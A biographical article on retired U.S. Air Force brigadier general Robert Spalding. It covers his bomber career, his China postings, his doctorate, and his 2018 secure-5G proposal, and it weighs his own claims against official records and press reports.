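# Robert Spalding: Air Force officer, China strategist and author

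## Bomber pilot and commander, 1991–2013

Robert S. Spalding III (born 1966) is a retired United States Air Force brigadier general, a one-star rank. He joined in 1991, flew the B-52 bomber from 1995 and the B-2 stealth bomber from 1998, and served in Baghdad in 2007 and early 2008. From 2011 to 2013 he held two senior posts in the unit that operates the B-2. During these years he also trained as a China specialist. He worked on China for the Joint Staff at the Pentagon from 2014 to 2016, represented the Defense Department at the embassy in Beijing from December 2016 to May 2017, then joined the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that advises the president on security policy. He left the council in January 2018 and retired from the Air Force that year. Since then he has written two books on China and founded a secure-communications company.

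Most of these dates come from his official service record, the U.S. Air Force's *Brigadier General Robert S. Spalding III*, current as of September 2018. It lists his assignments by month and his promotions by day, along with his training, decorations and aircraft. It is good evidence of where he was and what title he held, but it offers little on what he did there because it describes hardly any of the posts. It also has gaps and small errors. For example, it dates his Air War College degree to 2008 but lists him as a student there from July 2008 to June 2009.

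Spalding and his company have also supplied profiles of him to event organizers, publishers and Congress. One of these, hosted by the research firm NSI and dating from 2019 or later, contains several claims about his Air Force years that are missing from the official service record, including that he led forces in Libya and ran a project to give the B-2 secure global communications. Such profiles are reliable evidence of what Spalding claims. He may well be right about events that the Air Force never publicized, but these claims need a second source.

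### Flying the B-52 and the B-2

Spalding earned a bachelor's degree in agricultural business from Fresno State University in California in 1987. He received his commission in October 1991 through the university's Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students to become officers. His first job was on the ground, as officer in charge of strategic plans at the 21st Space Wing in Colorado, from March 1992 to August 1993. A wing is a large Air Force unit that usually runs a base. It has several groups, including an operations group that contains the flying squadrons.

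Spalding trained as a pilot at Laughlin Air Force Base in Texas until September 1994, then went to Louisiana to learn to fly the B-52, a large eight-engine bomber that dates from the 1950s. In June 1995 he joined the 23rd Bomb Squadron at Minot, North Dakota, where he started as a co-pilot and rose to aircraft commander, the pilot responsible for the aircraft and its crew.

In May 1998 Spalding moved to Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri to fly the B-2, which has a crew of two and can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. The unit chose its early pilots carefully. Col. Gregory Power, who then commanded the operations group, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With the First B-2 Squadron* that his youngest pilot was a midlevel captain. Most of the pilots had come from other bombers. Spalding had a similar background, having been a captain since 1995 and flown the B-52 for three years.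 The B-2 training course took about six months. In the 325th Bomb Squadron he flew both the B-2 and the T-38, a small jet trainer, and became the squadron's chief of training.

He left in 2001 for Chinese language training and then study in Shanghai, and returned to Whiteman in April 2004 as an instructor and evaluator pilot with the 393rd Bomb Squadron. Instructor pilots teach others to fly the aircraft, both in the simulator and in the air. Evaluators give the periodic flight exams that decide whether pilots, including instructors, stay qualified, so the posting suggests he was well regarded as a pilot. He was also assistant director of operations, helping to run the squadron's daily flying.

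The U.S. Air Force credits Spalding with more than 2,300 flight hours in the B-2, the B-52 and two training aircraft, and lists no combat missions. He was at Whiteman in 1999, when B-2s bombed Serbia, but his official service record does not show him on any of those flights. He was a language student in California when B-2s went to Afghanistan in 2001, and he was in Shanghai during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

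### The Pentagon and Baghdad

Spalding left flying in June 2006 to become military assistant to the deputy assistant secretary of defense at the Defense Prisoner of War/Missing Personnel Office in the Pentagon. The office's work includes accounting for Americans missing from past wars. In August 2007, during the surge of American troops in Iraq, he deployed to Baghdad as director of the Personal Security Coordination Center. He stayed until January 2008, then returned to the Pentagon office for five months as a deputy director for plans.

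The Air Force names the center but does not say what it did or how many people worked there. In the NSI biography, Spalding describes himself as a commander who "led forces" in Iraq and Libya, both on the ground and in the air. The Iraq claim matches a posting of about five months, but his title there was director, and the size of any force under him is unknown.

### "America's Two Air Forces"

In July 2008 Spalding entered the Air War College in Alabama, the Air Force's senior school for officers. In summer 2009 he published "America's Two Air Forces" in Air and Space Power Journal, the service's professional quarterly. The article covers only conventional combat aircraft, and Spalding sets aside nuclear operations, space, cyberspace, airlift, tankers and special operations.

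Spalding writes that civilian leaders and Congress doubted the Air Force's value, and that even its own members had begun to. He argues that the service had lost their confidence by trying to do everything well and forgetting its original purpose. He maintains that a separate air force is still needed, even though the Army, Navy and Marine Corps have their own aircraft, because those services had not been able to meet the demand for airpower in Iraq and Afghanistan without it. He adds that people at war tend to assume the next war will resemble the present one. In his view a superpower cannot take that risk, because it may one day have to fight a "peer competitor", a state of comparable strength, though he does not name a likely one.

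Spalding believes no single type of aircraft can serve at both ends of that range. Since the Cold War the Air Force had replaced the heavy bomber with the F-16 fighter as its core aircraft, and it was about to replace the F-16 with the Joint Strike Fighter, now known as the F-35. He proposes two forces instead and contrasts them point by point.

| | Air Force no. 1 | Air Force no. 2 |
|---|---|---|
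| Opponent | A peer competitor | Guerrillas and other irregular fighters |
| Purpose | To deter, by showing a ruler what he stands to lose | To persuade, by working with the other services and with allies who can afford only cheap aircraft |
| Reach | Long range | Long hours over one place |
| Concealment | Stealth technology, to get through modern air defenses | Flying too high for the enemy to see or hear |
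| Weapons | Accurate against fixed targets | Small, steerable in flight, for moving targets among civilians |
| Speed | Fast aircraft | Fast communications, so the aircraft can be slow |
| Control | Centralized | Decentralized |
| Aircraft | B-2, F-22 | A-10, Predator, Reaper |

Spalding includes the Joint Strike Fighter in neither force. He thinks it has too little range for the first and too little endurance for the second, and he objects that ordering 1,763 of them would build the whole Air Force around it. He would cut or cancel the program and spend the money on a new bomber, more F-22 fighters to escort it, and a cheap second force of drones and armed propeller-driven T-6 trainers. If the budget allowed only one force, he would choose the first "without question".

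Spalding draws on his time in Baghdad in an endnote on control. He writes that when local ground commanders direct the aircraft, the airmen assigned to them come to know the area's people and politics. A pilot who arrives overhead for a single sortie has to start afresh each time, and may pass over several such areas in one flight.

The article's weak point is its last paragraph. Spalding, himself a bomber pilot, concedes there that an Air Force unwilling to buy the second force could build more bombers instead, since bombers suit both kinds of war. If so, the country needs only one air force with a different core aircraft, a much more modest proposal than the title implies. The concession is also hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that expensive high technology gets in the way of irregular warfare. One of his examples doesn't fit his own definition of a bomber, which is an aircraft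 with at least the range and payload of a B-1, B-2 or B-52. He cites the 1986 American raid on Libya as a case in which the Pentagon relied heavily on the bomber to deter, but the Air Force flew that raid with F-111s, which fall well short of that standard.

Spalding states in the NSI biography that West Point often uses the article in its teaching, but he names no course or year. He held to the article's main premise. As a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2013–14, he wrote a rebuttal of the political scientist Robert Farley, who had proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States dissolve the Air Force and divide it among the other services. *Fighting for Airpower*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported the exchange and identified Spalding as a former vice commander of the 509th Bomb Wing.

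### Command at Whiteman

Spalding spent four years in the leadership of the 509th, the Air Force's only B-2 wing. He returned to Whiteman in June 2009 as the wing's chief of safety, became deputy commander of the 509th Operations Group a year later, and commanded the group from March 2011 to April 2012. He took command as a lieutenant colonel and was promoted to colonel on August 1, 2011.

The group commander is responsible for the combat readiness of the stealth bomber fleet and for training the people who fly and support it, according to Whiteman Air Force Base's *Colonel Robert W. Sturgill Jr*, the biography of a later holder of the post. Crews have to be ready for both nuclear and conventional missions. Other groups in the wing maintain the aircraft and run the base.

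From April 2012 to June 2013 Spalding was vice commander of the 509th Bomb Wing. Some online summaries of his career wrongly list the wing among his commands. Brig. Gen. Scott Vander Hamm commanded it when Spalding became vice commander. Brig. Gen. Thomas Bussiere succeeded Vander Hamm on June 18, 2012, as KSIS Radio reported in *Brigadier General Thomas A Bussiere Assumes Command of Whiteman Air Force Base*, and was still in command the following spring. Spalding correctly gave his title as vice commander in *Robert Spalding III*, his author note for the magazine The National Interest, written during his fellowship.

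### Did he lead forces in Libya?

B-2s bombed Libya in March 2011, the month Spalding took command of the operations group. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *509th BW supports Operation Odyssey Dawn*, three of them landed at Whiteman sometime after noon on March 20 after a mission of more than 25 hours, so they must have taken off on March 19. They dropped 45 bombs of 2,000 pounds each, targeting hardened aircraft shelters. A later anniversary article by Air Force Global Strike Command gives the take-off date as March 22, but that cannot be right, because Air Force Global Strike Command (2011) had announced the bombers' return on March 21.

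Spalding's official service record lists only "March 2011" for his move from deputy commander to commander of the group, so he may have held either post on March 19. His National Interest note suggests he was already commander, since he wrote that he commanded the group, "where he launched B-2s" during Odyssey Dawn, the American name for the operation. However, the note is his own account, and he gave no date for taking command.

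Either way, he was not in charge of the strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bombers Over Libya* (2011) traces the orders without naming Spalding. US Africa Command, which ran the operation, asked for bombers. The request went to US Strategic Command, then Air Force Global Strike Command, then the 8th Air Force in Louisiana, whose operations center planned the mission. Africa Command had tactical control of the B-2s once they reached the region. Whiteman was responsible for resting the pilots, preparing the aircraft and building the bombs. Public credit at Whiteman also went above the operations group. At the 2012 ceremony, the commander of the 8th Air Force praised Vander Hamm, the wing commander, for directing the B-2s that bombed Libya.

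Spalding could reasonably say that he "launched B-2s", since he was a senior officer of the group that supplied the crews, whether as its commander or its deputy that day, but his claim to have "led forces" in Libya overstates his role. The bombers flew from Missouri and back without landing, and there is no evidence that Spalding was aboard or had any authority over the attack.

### The B-2 communications project

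Spalding also claims in the NSI biography that he led a quick project to fit the B-2 with secure global communications "at almost no cost to the government". He gives no date, name or budget for the project, though he mentions it directly after his command of the operations group. It does not appear in the official service record.

The Air Force recognized the need at the time and had a formal three-stage program to give the B-2 a secure satellite link at extremely high frequency, but the program was slow and expensive. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, reported that flight tests of the first stage began in September 2010 and continued through the 2011 fiscal year. A new antenna was to follow in the second stage. Space Daily's *Northrop Grumman Awarded Contract to Develop EHF SatComms Antenna for B2 Bomber* (2011) put the contract to begin designing the antenna at $372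 million, for a system that would carry data up to 100 times faster than the existing one.

Spalding's account is plausible but uncorroborated. The permanent system was years away, so a B-2 unit had good reason to try something cheaper in the meantime, and an operations group commander would have been well placed to push for it. If the project existed as he describes it, it was separate from the formal program and far smaller, so the $372 million contract does not show how much he saved the government.

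## Chinese language, a doctorate and the Beijing embassy, 2001–2017

Spalding's work on China began with an Olmsted scholarship, which he won in 2001 after three years at Whiteman. It was one of three that went to Air Force officers that year.

### Monterey and Shanghai

The Olmsted Scholar Program sends young officers abroad for graduate study in the local language. It began in 1959 and lasts two and a half to three years, according to the Olmsted Foundation's *Our Story*. The Air Force Personnel Center's *AF selects six for Olmsted Scholar Program* divides that time into up to a year of language training and two years at a foreign university. Scholars find their own housing and schools for their children.

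The armed services nominate candidates for their performance, aptitude and potential for senior leadership, and the foundation makes the final choice. In 1971 the foundation increased the number of scholars per service from two to three, adding one from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. Spalding had joined through the corps, so he may have filled that place if the rule still applied in 2001. Many scholars have reached senior positions, including Robert McFarlane, who became Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. But the program selects officers who already show potential for leadership, so their later success is weak evidence of the scholarship's effect.

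Spalding studied Mandarin at the Defense Language Institute in Monterey, California, from June 2001 to June 2002, and graduated with distinguished graduate honors. He was at Tongji University in Shanghai from July 2002 to April 2004. The U.S. Air Force describes him as a graduate research student there, but lists no research topic or degree from Tongji.

Spalding told The Jordan Harbinger Show, an interview podcast, that he had lived among the Chinese people for "almost three years". His official service record accounts for a little over two years, with about 21 months in Shanghai and another five or six at the embassy in Beijing more than a decade later.

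### A doctorate in economics and mathematics

Spalding received his doctorate from the University of Missouri–Kansas City in 2007. His official service record does not list the date he enrolled. He flew the B-2 at Whiteman, about 70 miles from Kansas City, until June 2006 and then worked at the Pentagon, so he probably did much of the work while on full-time duty.

His first listed publication, *A micro-movement model with Bayes estimation via filtering* (Tsui, Spalding and Zeng, 2006), is about measuring "trading noise" and trading cost in financial markets. If a share is worth $20.07, one buyer might pay $20.10, the next seller might accept $20.05, and a third trade might go through at $20.00 because people like round numbers, a habit economists call price clustering. The differences between these prices and the share's true value are the noise. They can cost traders money, because someone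 who buys slightly above the true value and sells slightly below it loses on each round trip, even without paying a commission.

Nobody can see the true value. The catalog entry for *A micro-movement model with Bayes estimation via filtering* has no abstract, but its keywords (counting process, Bayesian inference, price clustering and high-frequency data) match a model that Zeng (2003) had proposed three years earlier in *A Partially Observed Model for Micromovement of Asset Prices with Bayes Estimation*. In models of this kind, each possible price has a counter that goes up by one whenever a trade takes place at that price. How fast each counter rises depends on the hidden value and a few other unknowns, such as how noisy the trading is. Estimating a hidden, changing quantity from noisy observations is called filtering, which engineers also use to track aircraft by radar.

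The Bayesian part is the rule for learning from each trade. The statistician starts with many guesses about the hidden value and the other unknowns, and gives each guess a probability. Every new trade then changes those probabilities:

new probability of a guess ∝ (chance of this trade if the guess is right) × (old probability of the guess)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. The model also allows the value itself to change between trades. After thousands of trades, most of the probability falls within a narrow range of guesses, which gives an estimate of the noise. According to Zeng's abstract, the method's main advantage is that it uses the price and time of every trade.

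Zeng, who taught at Kansas City, had already worked out the general theory that the 2006 paper applied. The catalog entry gives no results, and it is unclear how the three authors divided the work. Even so, the paper is good evidence that Spalding's doctoral work involved serious probability theory.

His dissertation was about China. It dealt with how businessmen there perceived risk after two crises between China and the United States.

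The first crisis began on May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, when an American B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had hit the building by mistake. The bomber came from Spalding's base, though nothing links him to the mission. Protests spread across China, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2019) judges that a slow and insufficient American response made matters worse. *An Angle on Nationalism in China Today* reports Zhao's survey of 1,211 students at three elite Beijing universities, conducted about four months after the bombing. Most believed the bombing was deliberate, but Zhao concluded that their anger during the protests was more a momentary outrage than the result of a long-term trend.

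The second came on April 1, 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, according to *China Incident* (2023), a Defense Intelligence Agency podcast episode. Spalding started his Mandarin course two months after the collision.

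Such crises worry foreign companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Businesses in China Out on a Limb* lists sudden public anger, militant employees, unexplained shipment delays and official demands that local staff hand over confidential information. The two events are also useful to compare, since the first brought crowds onto the streets while the second was mostly a dispute between governments. The official service record gives only the dissertation's title, and neither the text nor an abstract appears to be openly available, so it is unclear which businessmen Spalding studied, what data and method he used, or what he found.

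### From New York to the Joint Staff

Spalding spent the year from July 2013 as a military fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organization in New York. The fellowship gives serving officers a year away from military duties to study, write and meet people outside the armed forces.

By his own account, one of those people changed the direction of his career. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show that a contact with a hedge fund invested in China sent him a briefing about companies that had come under covert pressure. One was a chemical company whose owner, a private equity firm, planned to take it public after five years. Its performance slipped in the fourth year, and within a month a Chinese company offered to buy it for 30% less than it was worth. Auditors then found that hackers had broken into the chemical company and its owner. Spalding said the hackers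 had removed occasional sales bids and altered supply orders, so 900 units arrived instead of 1,000, and had kept the losses too small to set off an alarm.

Spalding said that, as a B-2 pilot with a doctorate in economics, he recognized the logic of an air campaign, with data and finance in place of bombs. He had thought differently when he first read *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two colonels of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The book treats almost anything as a possible weapon, and he recalled reading it when it came out and dismissing it as "ridiculous".

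Spalding's story about the chemical company is hard to check because he doesn't name the businesses or his contact, and he was guessing about who had helped the Chinese buyer. He also said the 30% discount exactly matched the company's decline, but put the fall in sales efficiency at only 2% to 3%. Higher supply costs might explain the difference, but he did not calculate their effect.

His biographies differ on when this work began. The author note in *Stealth War* (2019), his first book on China, mentions six years of effort against the party's influence, which is consistent with a start around the time of the fellowship. The NSI biography gives almost a decade. His dissertation shows that his academic interest in business and political risk in China predates both.

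From June 2014 to July 2016, Spalding held his first full-time job on China, as chief of the China, Mongolia, Taiwan Division in J-5, the Joint Staff's directorate for strategy, plans and policy. The Joint Staff supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military adviser. Its regional divisions draft advice on their countries, prepare senior officers for meetings with foreign counterparts and work with other government departments on policy.

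In *Stealth War* Spalding calls himself the chairman's "chief China strategist". The phrase also appears in the opening summary of his official service record, but the record's list of assignments gives only the division title. The NSI biography calls him only "a former China strategist". "Chief China strategist" is a fair informal description of the person who ran the China office, but it was not his title, and it makes him sound closer to the chairman than he was. He was a colonel, and he had superiors in J-5 between him and the chairman.

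### Defense attaché in Beijing

Spalding became a brigadier general on November 2, 2016, and took up his post in Beijing in December. His official service record has no entry between July and December. He may have spent some of that time preparing for the embassy, since officers usually take a course before they become attachés.

His full title was Senior Defense Official and Defense Attaché. In Beijing, the holder represents the Defense Department, advises the ambassador on military matters and deals with the PLA. Much of the work is routine, such as arranging visits and reporting on military developments, but the attaché can also have to negotiate in a crisis. The Wire China reports that Neal Sealock, the defense attaché in 2001, handled the talks over the EP-3 crew and regularly briefed President George W. Bush.

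Spalding left for the White House in May 2017 after about half a year in Beijing, his only diplomatic posting. This makes it hard to accept another claim in the NSI biography, that he held "senior positions of strategy and diplomacy" in the Defense and State Departments for more than 26 years. The official service record lists no State Department job, and an attaché belongs to the Defense Department despite working in an embassy. Twenty-six years is roughly the length of his whole career as an officer, including his years as a student pilot and B-52 co-pilot.

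### The underwater drone

The best-known event of Spalding's time in Beijing happened almost as soon as he arrived. On December 15, 2016, the USNS Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship with a civilian crew, was picking up two underwater drones about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of them. The Americans demanded the drone back by radio, but the Chinese crew sailed away, saying they were "returning to normal operations". *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) gives the Pentagon's account.

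The drone, an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV), was a five-foot metal tube with fins, according to Spokane Public Radio's *With Drone Incident, China Sends A Message To U.S* (2016). The Pentagon said it was unclassified and collected "military oceanographic data" such as salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound, so the work was not purely scientific. Yue Gang, a retired Chinese colonel, told the broadcaster that the Bowditch was basically a spy ship.

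On December 16, the Pentagon made the seizure public and demanded the drone's return. It argued that the drone had sovereign immunity, meaning other states may not seize it. The United States also issued a demarche, a formal diplomatic protest (Michigan Public, 2016).

China's Defense Ministry announced on December 17 that it would return the drone. The ministry said a Chinese ship had found an unidentified object and checked it to protect passing vessels, according to Fortune's *China to Return Seized U.S. Drone* (2016). American officials replied that the Chinese ship had been following the Bowditch and that the drone's origin was never in doubt, according to Spokane Public Radio's *China Returns U.S. Navy Drone Seized In South China Sea* (2016). The ministry also said the two countries had been in contact throughout, and accused Washington of "hyping up" the incident. The Pentagon confirmed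 the same day that it had reached an understanding through "direct engagement with Chinese authorities", as quoted in Perlez and Rosenberg's *China Agrees to Return Seized Drone, Ending Standoff, Pentagon Says* (2016). President-elect Donald Trump accused China of stealing the drone, then tweeted that China could keep it.

The two sides still had to agree on the details of the handover. It took place at noon on Tuesday, December 20, according to the Chinese statement in Chinascope's *China's Defense Ministry*. Wong (2016), in *China returns U.S. underwater drone seized in South China Sea*, reported that a Chinese ship passed the drone to the USS Mustin near where it had been seized. The Pentagon still called the seizure illegal, and China's Foreign Ministry said there was no basis for that claim.

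### Did he negotiate its return?

According to the NSI biography and the author note for *Stealth War*, Spalding "averted a diplomatic crisis" by negotiating without a translator with the PLA for the drone's return. No independent source found so far names him as the negotiator. Cronk, Fortune and Wong name no negotiator, and the official service record does not mention the incident.

The claim that he took part in the talks is still plausible. His official service record places him in Beijing that month but does not give his arrival date. Dealing with the PLA was his job, Sealock had done the same in 2001, and the Pentagon's phrase "direct engagement" would cover talks through the embassy. Spalding also had the language training to manage without a translator, although he had graduated with distinction 14 years earlier and no later test of his Mandarin is public.

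It is much more doubtful that he averted a crisis. Two days after taking the drone, China publicly promised to return it. The dispute was over one piece of unclassified equipment, whereas the EP-3 collision had left a pilot dead and 24 Americans in custody. Michael Raska, a military analyst in Singapore, told Wong that neither country had a strategic interest in escalating beyond such low-level incidents. Spalding may well have settled the terms of the handover in Mandarin, but China probably would have returned the drone anyway.

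## The National Security Council and the 5G proposal, 2017–2018

In May 2017 Spalding moved from the Beijing embassy to the White House as senior director for strategic planning on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC). The Air Force lent him to the NSC for a limited time, an arrangement called a detail. AFCEA's notice of his appointment, *Spalding Assigned to National Security Council*, gives only his job title, and his official service record does not describe the work either. The NSC had separate offices for Asia and cybersecurity, so neither China nor network security was automatically his responsibility.

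In *I tried to warn the National Security Council about China* (The Spectator Australia, 2020), an edited excerpt from *Stealth War*, Spalding writes that he arrived at the NSC aiming to teach his colleagues about China's ambitions and to secure 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. He lacked the clout to press his view of China directly, so he organized a series of talks called "Winning without War", open to the whole NSC staff, on economic, political, information and legal warfare. The first grew so heated that one participant more or less called another a "panda-hugger". Spalding calls the talks "extremely influential" and believes they led to an invitation to contribute to the administration's National Security Strategy.

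### "Chief architect" of the National Security Strategy

On December 18, 2017, President Trump released his first National Security Strategy, a public document that sets out an administration's priorities and its view of threats. Spalding's claim about his part in the strategy has grown over time. A profile on the audio site Global Player, from his last months in the Air Force, calls him chief architect of "the framework for national competition" in the strategy. NSI's *Gen. Rob Spalding bio* (2020) calls him chief architect of the strategy itself, as does a later profile that his company, SEMPRE, supplied to Congress.

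People who followed the drafting credit others with the strategy and do not list Spalding. William Inboden, a historian of national security policy, introduced a set of expert reviews in *Policy Roundtable* the week the strategy came out. He congratulated the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, and his staff, "especially Nadia Schadlow and Seth Center" (Inboden 2017). Pentz (2017), in *Trump's National Security Strategy*, drew on newspaper and radio reports to list three main authors: McMaster, his deputy Dina Powell, and Schadlow.

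Interviewed as the strategy's primary author in Statecraft's *How the National Security Strategy Gets Made*, Schadlow says she set the agenda and held about 12 significant meetings with officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Treasury and other departments. She asked for papers of two or three pages on disputed points, such as how to treat national sovereignty. She sometimes circulated drafts as PDFs so that officials could tell her what was wrong but not easily rewrite her sentences. This is her own account, but it is detailed and agrees with what Inboden and Pentz wrote in 2017.

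Spalding describes a smaller role for himself in his book than his biographies do. He writes that he was invited "to contribute" and to help lay out policy on China and 5G, and he claims only one sentence: "We will improve America's digital infrastructure by deploying a secure 5G Internet capability nationwide." That sentence is in the strategy. Curry (2017), in *5G Wireless Deployment a National Security Priority, Says White House*, quoted it four days after the release and counted it as one of only two mentions of technology infrastructure.

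Spalding probably got the sentence on 5G into the strategy. He was working on a detailed plan for a secure 5G network at the time, and nobody else is known to have claimed the sentence. The Hudson Institute (2020) also credits him with putting 5G into the strategy, but he has been a fellow there and its article cites no evidence. He may also have influenced the sections on China, though no independent source reports this. The evidence supports calling him a contributor to the strategy but not its chief architect.

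### The leaked presentation

The 5G plan consisted of a short slide deck and a long memo, the National Security Council's *Secure 5G* (2018), subtitled "The Eisenhower National Highway System for the Information Age". Spalding was finishing the plan around the time the strategy came out on December 18. One slide lists 36 of 56 states and territories as joining FirstNet, a network for emergency services. According to Urgent Communications' *Secure 5G network needed in the U.S*, that count was correct only from December 15 to 18. The memo refers to the strategy's release as a past event.

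Spalding calls China the "dominant malicious actor" in the information domain and the dominant force in making and running networks. He writes that China reserved up to 70% of its mobile equipment market for its own manufacturers, Huawei and ZTE, and had extended an estimated $100 billion line of credit for Huawei's deals abroad. Huawei's share of the world market for mobile radio equipment had risen from about 11% in 2011 to at least the level of its European rivals, Ericsson or Nokia. American firms still made chips and routers, but none of the big suppliers of radio equipment was American.

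Informal restrictions already kept Huawei out of the main American networks, so Spalding was mostly concerned about the future. He expected most 5G traffic to pass between machines, such as cars and factory equipment, and to produce the data that artificial intelligence learns from. Whoever led in 5G would therefore gain a "tremendous advantage" in AI. Much of the case for urgency depends on this claim, but the memo labels it an assumption, while labeling some other statements as facts. The link between 5G and AI leadership is also weak, because Spalding attributes China's lead in data to its lack of privacy rules, and a new American network would not change that difference.

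### One network or several

Mobile carriers need spectrum, the radio frequencies that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses. Low frequencies travel far but carry less data, while high frequencies carry more but are easily blocked, so they need many more cell sites. Spalding wanted the 500 megahertz (MHz) in the middle range, from 3.7 to 4.2 gigahertz. He thought a network there could use the existing 4G towers and about 20% more towers.

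Spalding compared two ways of using the band. In the "single block" option, the United States would "build and run one physical network" across the whole band and lease capacity to the carriers, which would sell service to the public. In the "multi-block" option, carriers would each receive about 100 MHz and build their own competing networks. He preferred the single block because it would be faster and engineers could design security into it from the start.

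His argument about speed is only partly right. An appendix shows that data rates rise in proportion to the width of the channel:

average speed in megabits per second ≈ 8 × width in MHz

A 100 MHz channel averages about 800 megabits per second, and a 400 MHz channel about 3,200. (The main text gives a lower figure for 100 MHz, about 400, without explaining the difference.) Because capacity rises in proportion to channel width, five 100 MHz networks can carry as much traffic in total as one 500 MHz network. The single network would still give each device a higher top speed and let one carrier's customers use capacity that another's had left idle.

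Satellite companies were already using these frequencies. Spalding warned that lawsuits and regulatory delays could hold up the multi-block option for five years or more, which he called "potentially fatal". But a single network would also have required these companies to move or share the frequencies. He assumed that the government could act faster by treating cyberattacks as an emergency, and that satellite operators could "easily" switch to fiber. In a bracketed comment left in the text, Nokia cautioned that the operators and some of their customers strongly disagreed.

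### The timetable

Spalding proposed to cover the 15 largest markets within 18 months and the top 30 within 24 months, and to complete the full network within three years. The proposal gives the number of markets in the full network as a placeholder, "xx". He also promised completion by the end of Trump's first term, in January 2021, but the project calendar begins in July 2018, so a three-year build would have finished about six months late.

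The plan depended on overriding local rules about where companies could put equipment. Spalding cited Ericsson, which was struggling to build in the Seattle area because each municipality had its own approval process. He argued that if the government secured the network, it could invoke national security to impose a single standard and use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. He wrote that this approach had no disadvantages.

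Military needs were a large part of Spalding's argument for moving quickly. He wrote that the F-35 fighter could not make full use of its sensors because military networks were too slow, and that building a separate military system would be like building a second interstate highway network. He wanted the network to identify attackers and respond to them, and wrote that the first step in controlling chaos is "to take away anonymity". The memo does not estimate the whole network's cost.

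### Reaction

The news site Axios published the documents on January 28, 2018. Axios' *Scoop* (2018) reported that an NSC official had recently presented them to senior officials at other agencies, and that Trump's team was considering an "unprecedented federal takeover" of part of the mobile network. A source familiar with the drafting told Axios that the published version was old and that a newer one took no position on whether the government should build and own the network.

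That evening a senior official confirmed the gist to Reuters. The official said the debate was at a low level and would not reach the president for six to eight months, and that a consortium of carriers might build the network instead (Reuters, *The Trump Administration Is Considering Building a 5G Network to Counter Cyberspying*, 2018).

On Monday the plan met opposition from almost every side. Ajit Pai, the Republican chairman of the FCC, called a nationalized network a "costly and counterproductive distraction", and other commissioners agreed. The wireless trade association CTIA asked the government to keep the free-market policies that CTIA credited for American leadership in 4G. Axios (2018) found that three of the four big carriers declined to comment or did not reply. AT&T said it could not discuss a plan it had not seen, but that the industry's work on 5G was "already well down the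 road". In an appendix on likely reactions, Spalding had predicted strong support from T-Mobile and mixed views from AT&T and Verizon.

Politicians in both parties condemned the idea. *Here's What You Need To Know About That 'Nationalized 5G' Proposal* (Meyer, 2018) quoted Greg Walden, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for telecommunications, as saying, "We're not Venezuela." The White House also retreated, and *WH said it has no plans to build a 5G wireless network* (Romm, 2018) reported that the administration had no current plans to build one. Press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders said that discussions were at "the very earliest stages" and that the only decision so far was that the country needed a secure network. Officials also played the plan down as the work of low-level staff, although Spalding was a brigadier general and a senior director.

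Outside experts doubted that the plan would work. In Scientific American's *Trump Administration Idea for Nationalized 5G Falls Flat*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that Congress would have to approve the spending and that there was no evidence a government network would be more secure than a private one. Dean Bubley, a telecoms analyst, told Meyer that national coverage would take a decade or more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, pointed out that the network would still have to connect to the ordinary internet and would be exposed to its dangers. But he could also see why a government might want to control such a network, since it could more easily insist on taking suppliers' equipment apart to look for flaws, restrict the network to essential use in an emergency, and carry out surveillance.

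### Wheeler's objection and Lewis's reply

Tom Wheeler, who had chaired the FCC under President Obama, agreed that 5G needed better security but thought the Trump administration had created much of the problem. In *Building a secure 5G network without nationalization*, he wrote that his FCC had required new 5G technology to have security built in, and that Pai had rescinded the rule on taking office. He argued that state ownership discourages efficiency, citing Australia's failed attempt at a government-owned wholesale fiber network. He also argued that the leak would make carriers hesitate to invest.

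Wheeler was defending his own record, and he misread one figure. He wrote of spending $200 billion to nationalize fiber capacity, but Spalding had quoted that sum as the estimated cost of the fiber needed for high-frequency 5G and said his own plan would need much less. Wheeler was still right on his main point, that the government could have required carriers to meet security standards without owning anything.

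James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought the plan was a bad idea. But in March 2018 he wrote in CSIS's *Telecom and National Security* that none of its critics had an alternative, and that "at least it was a plan and not wishful thinking". Only four companies still supplied major telecom infrastructure: Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and ZTE. Lewis argued that banning the Chinese firms from the United States would only delay American dependence on them. He considered three remedies: developing ways to run secure networks on untrusted equipment, subsidizing an American manufacturer, and subsidizing Nokia and Ericsson. He preferred the last because the two European companies were already in the business.

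Lewis was unfair to Wheeler, who had offered an alternative for network security, but Lewis was right that security rules would not create new suppliers. Spalding's plan did not fully solve that problem either. He hoped foreign manufacturers would move production to the United States, and reported that some were willing, but a government network would still have relied on much the same companies as the carriers did.

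The administration eventually kept Spalding's priority of securing 5G but dropped his preferred method. The White House later said that protection "will not come through network nationalization", and pointed instead to a 2019 order allowing the government to review risky foreign technology. The official 5G strategy that followed relies on close work with industry, and NTIA's *National Strategy to Secure 5G Implementation Plan* is meant to put it into effect.

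### Did he propose nationalization?

Spalding says he did not propose nationalizing the 5G network. He told Axios in 2021 that he had wanted the government to play a broader role in securing new networks, or perhaps to push the big carriers to work together. In *Stealth War*, he describes a private company that would build the network on military spectrum and lease capacity to retail providers. The Hudson Institute calls the story of a nationalization scheme a "lie".

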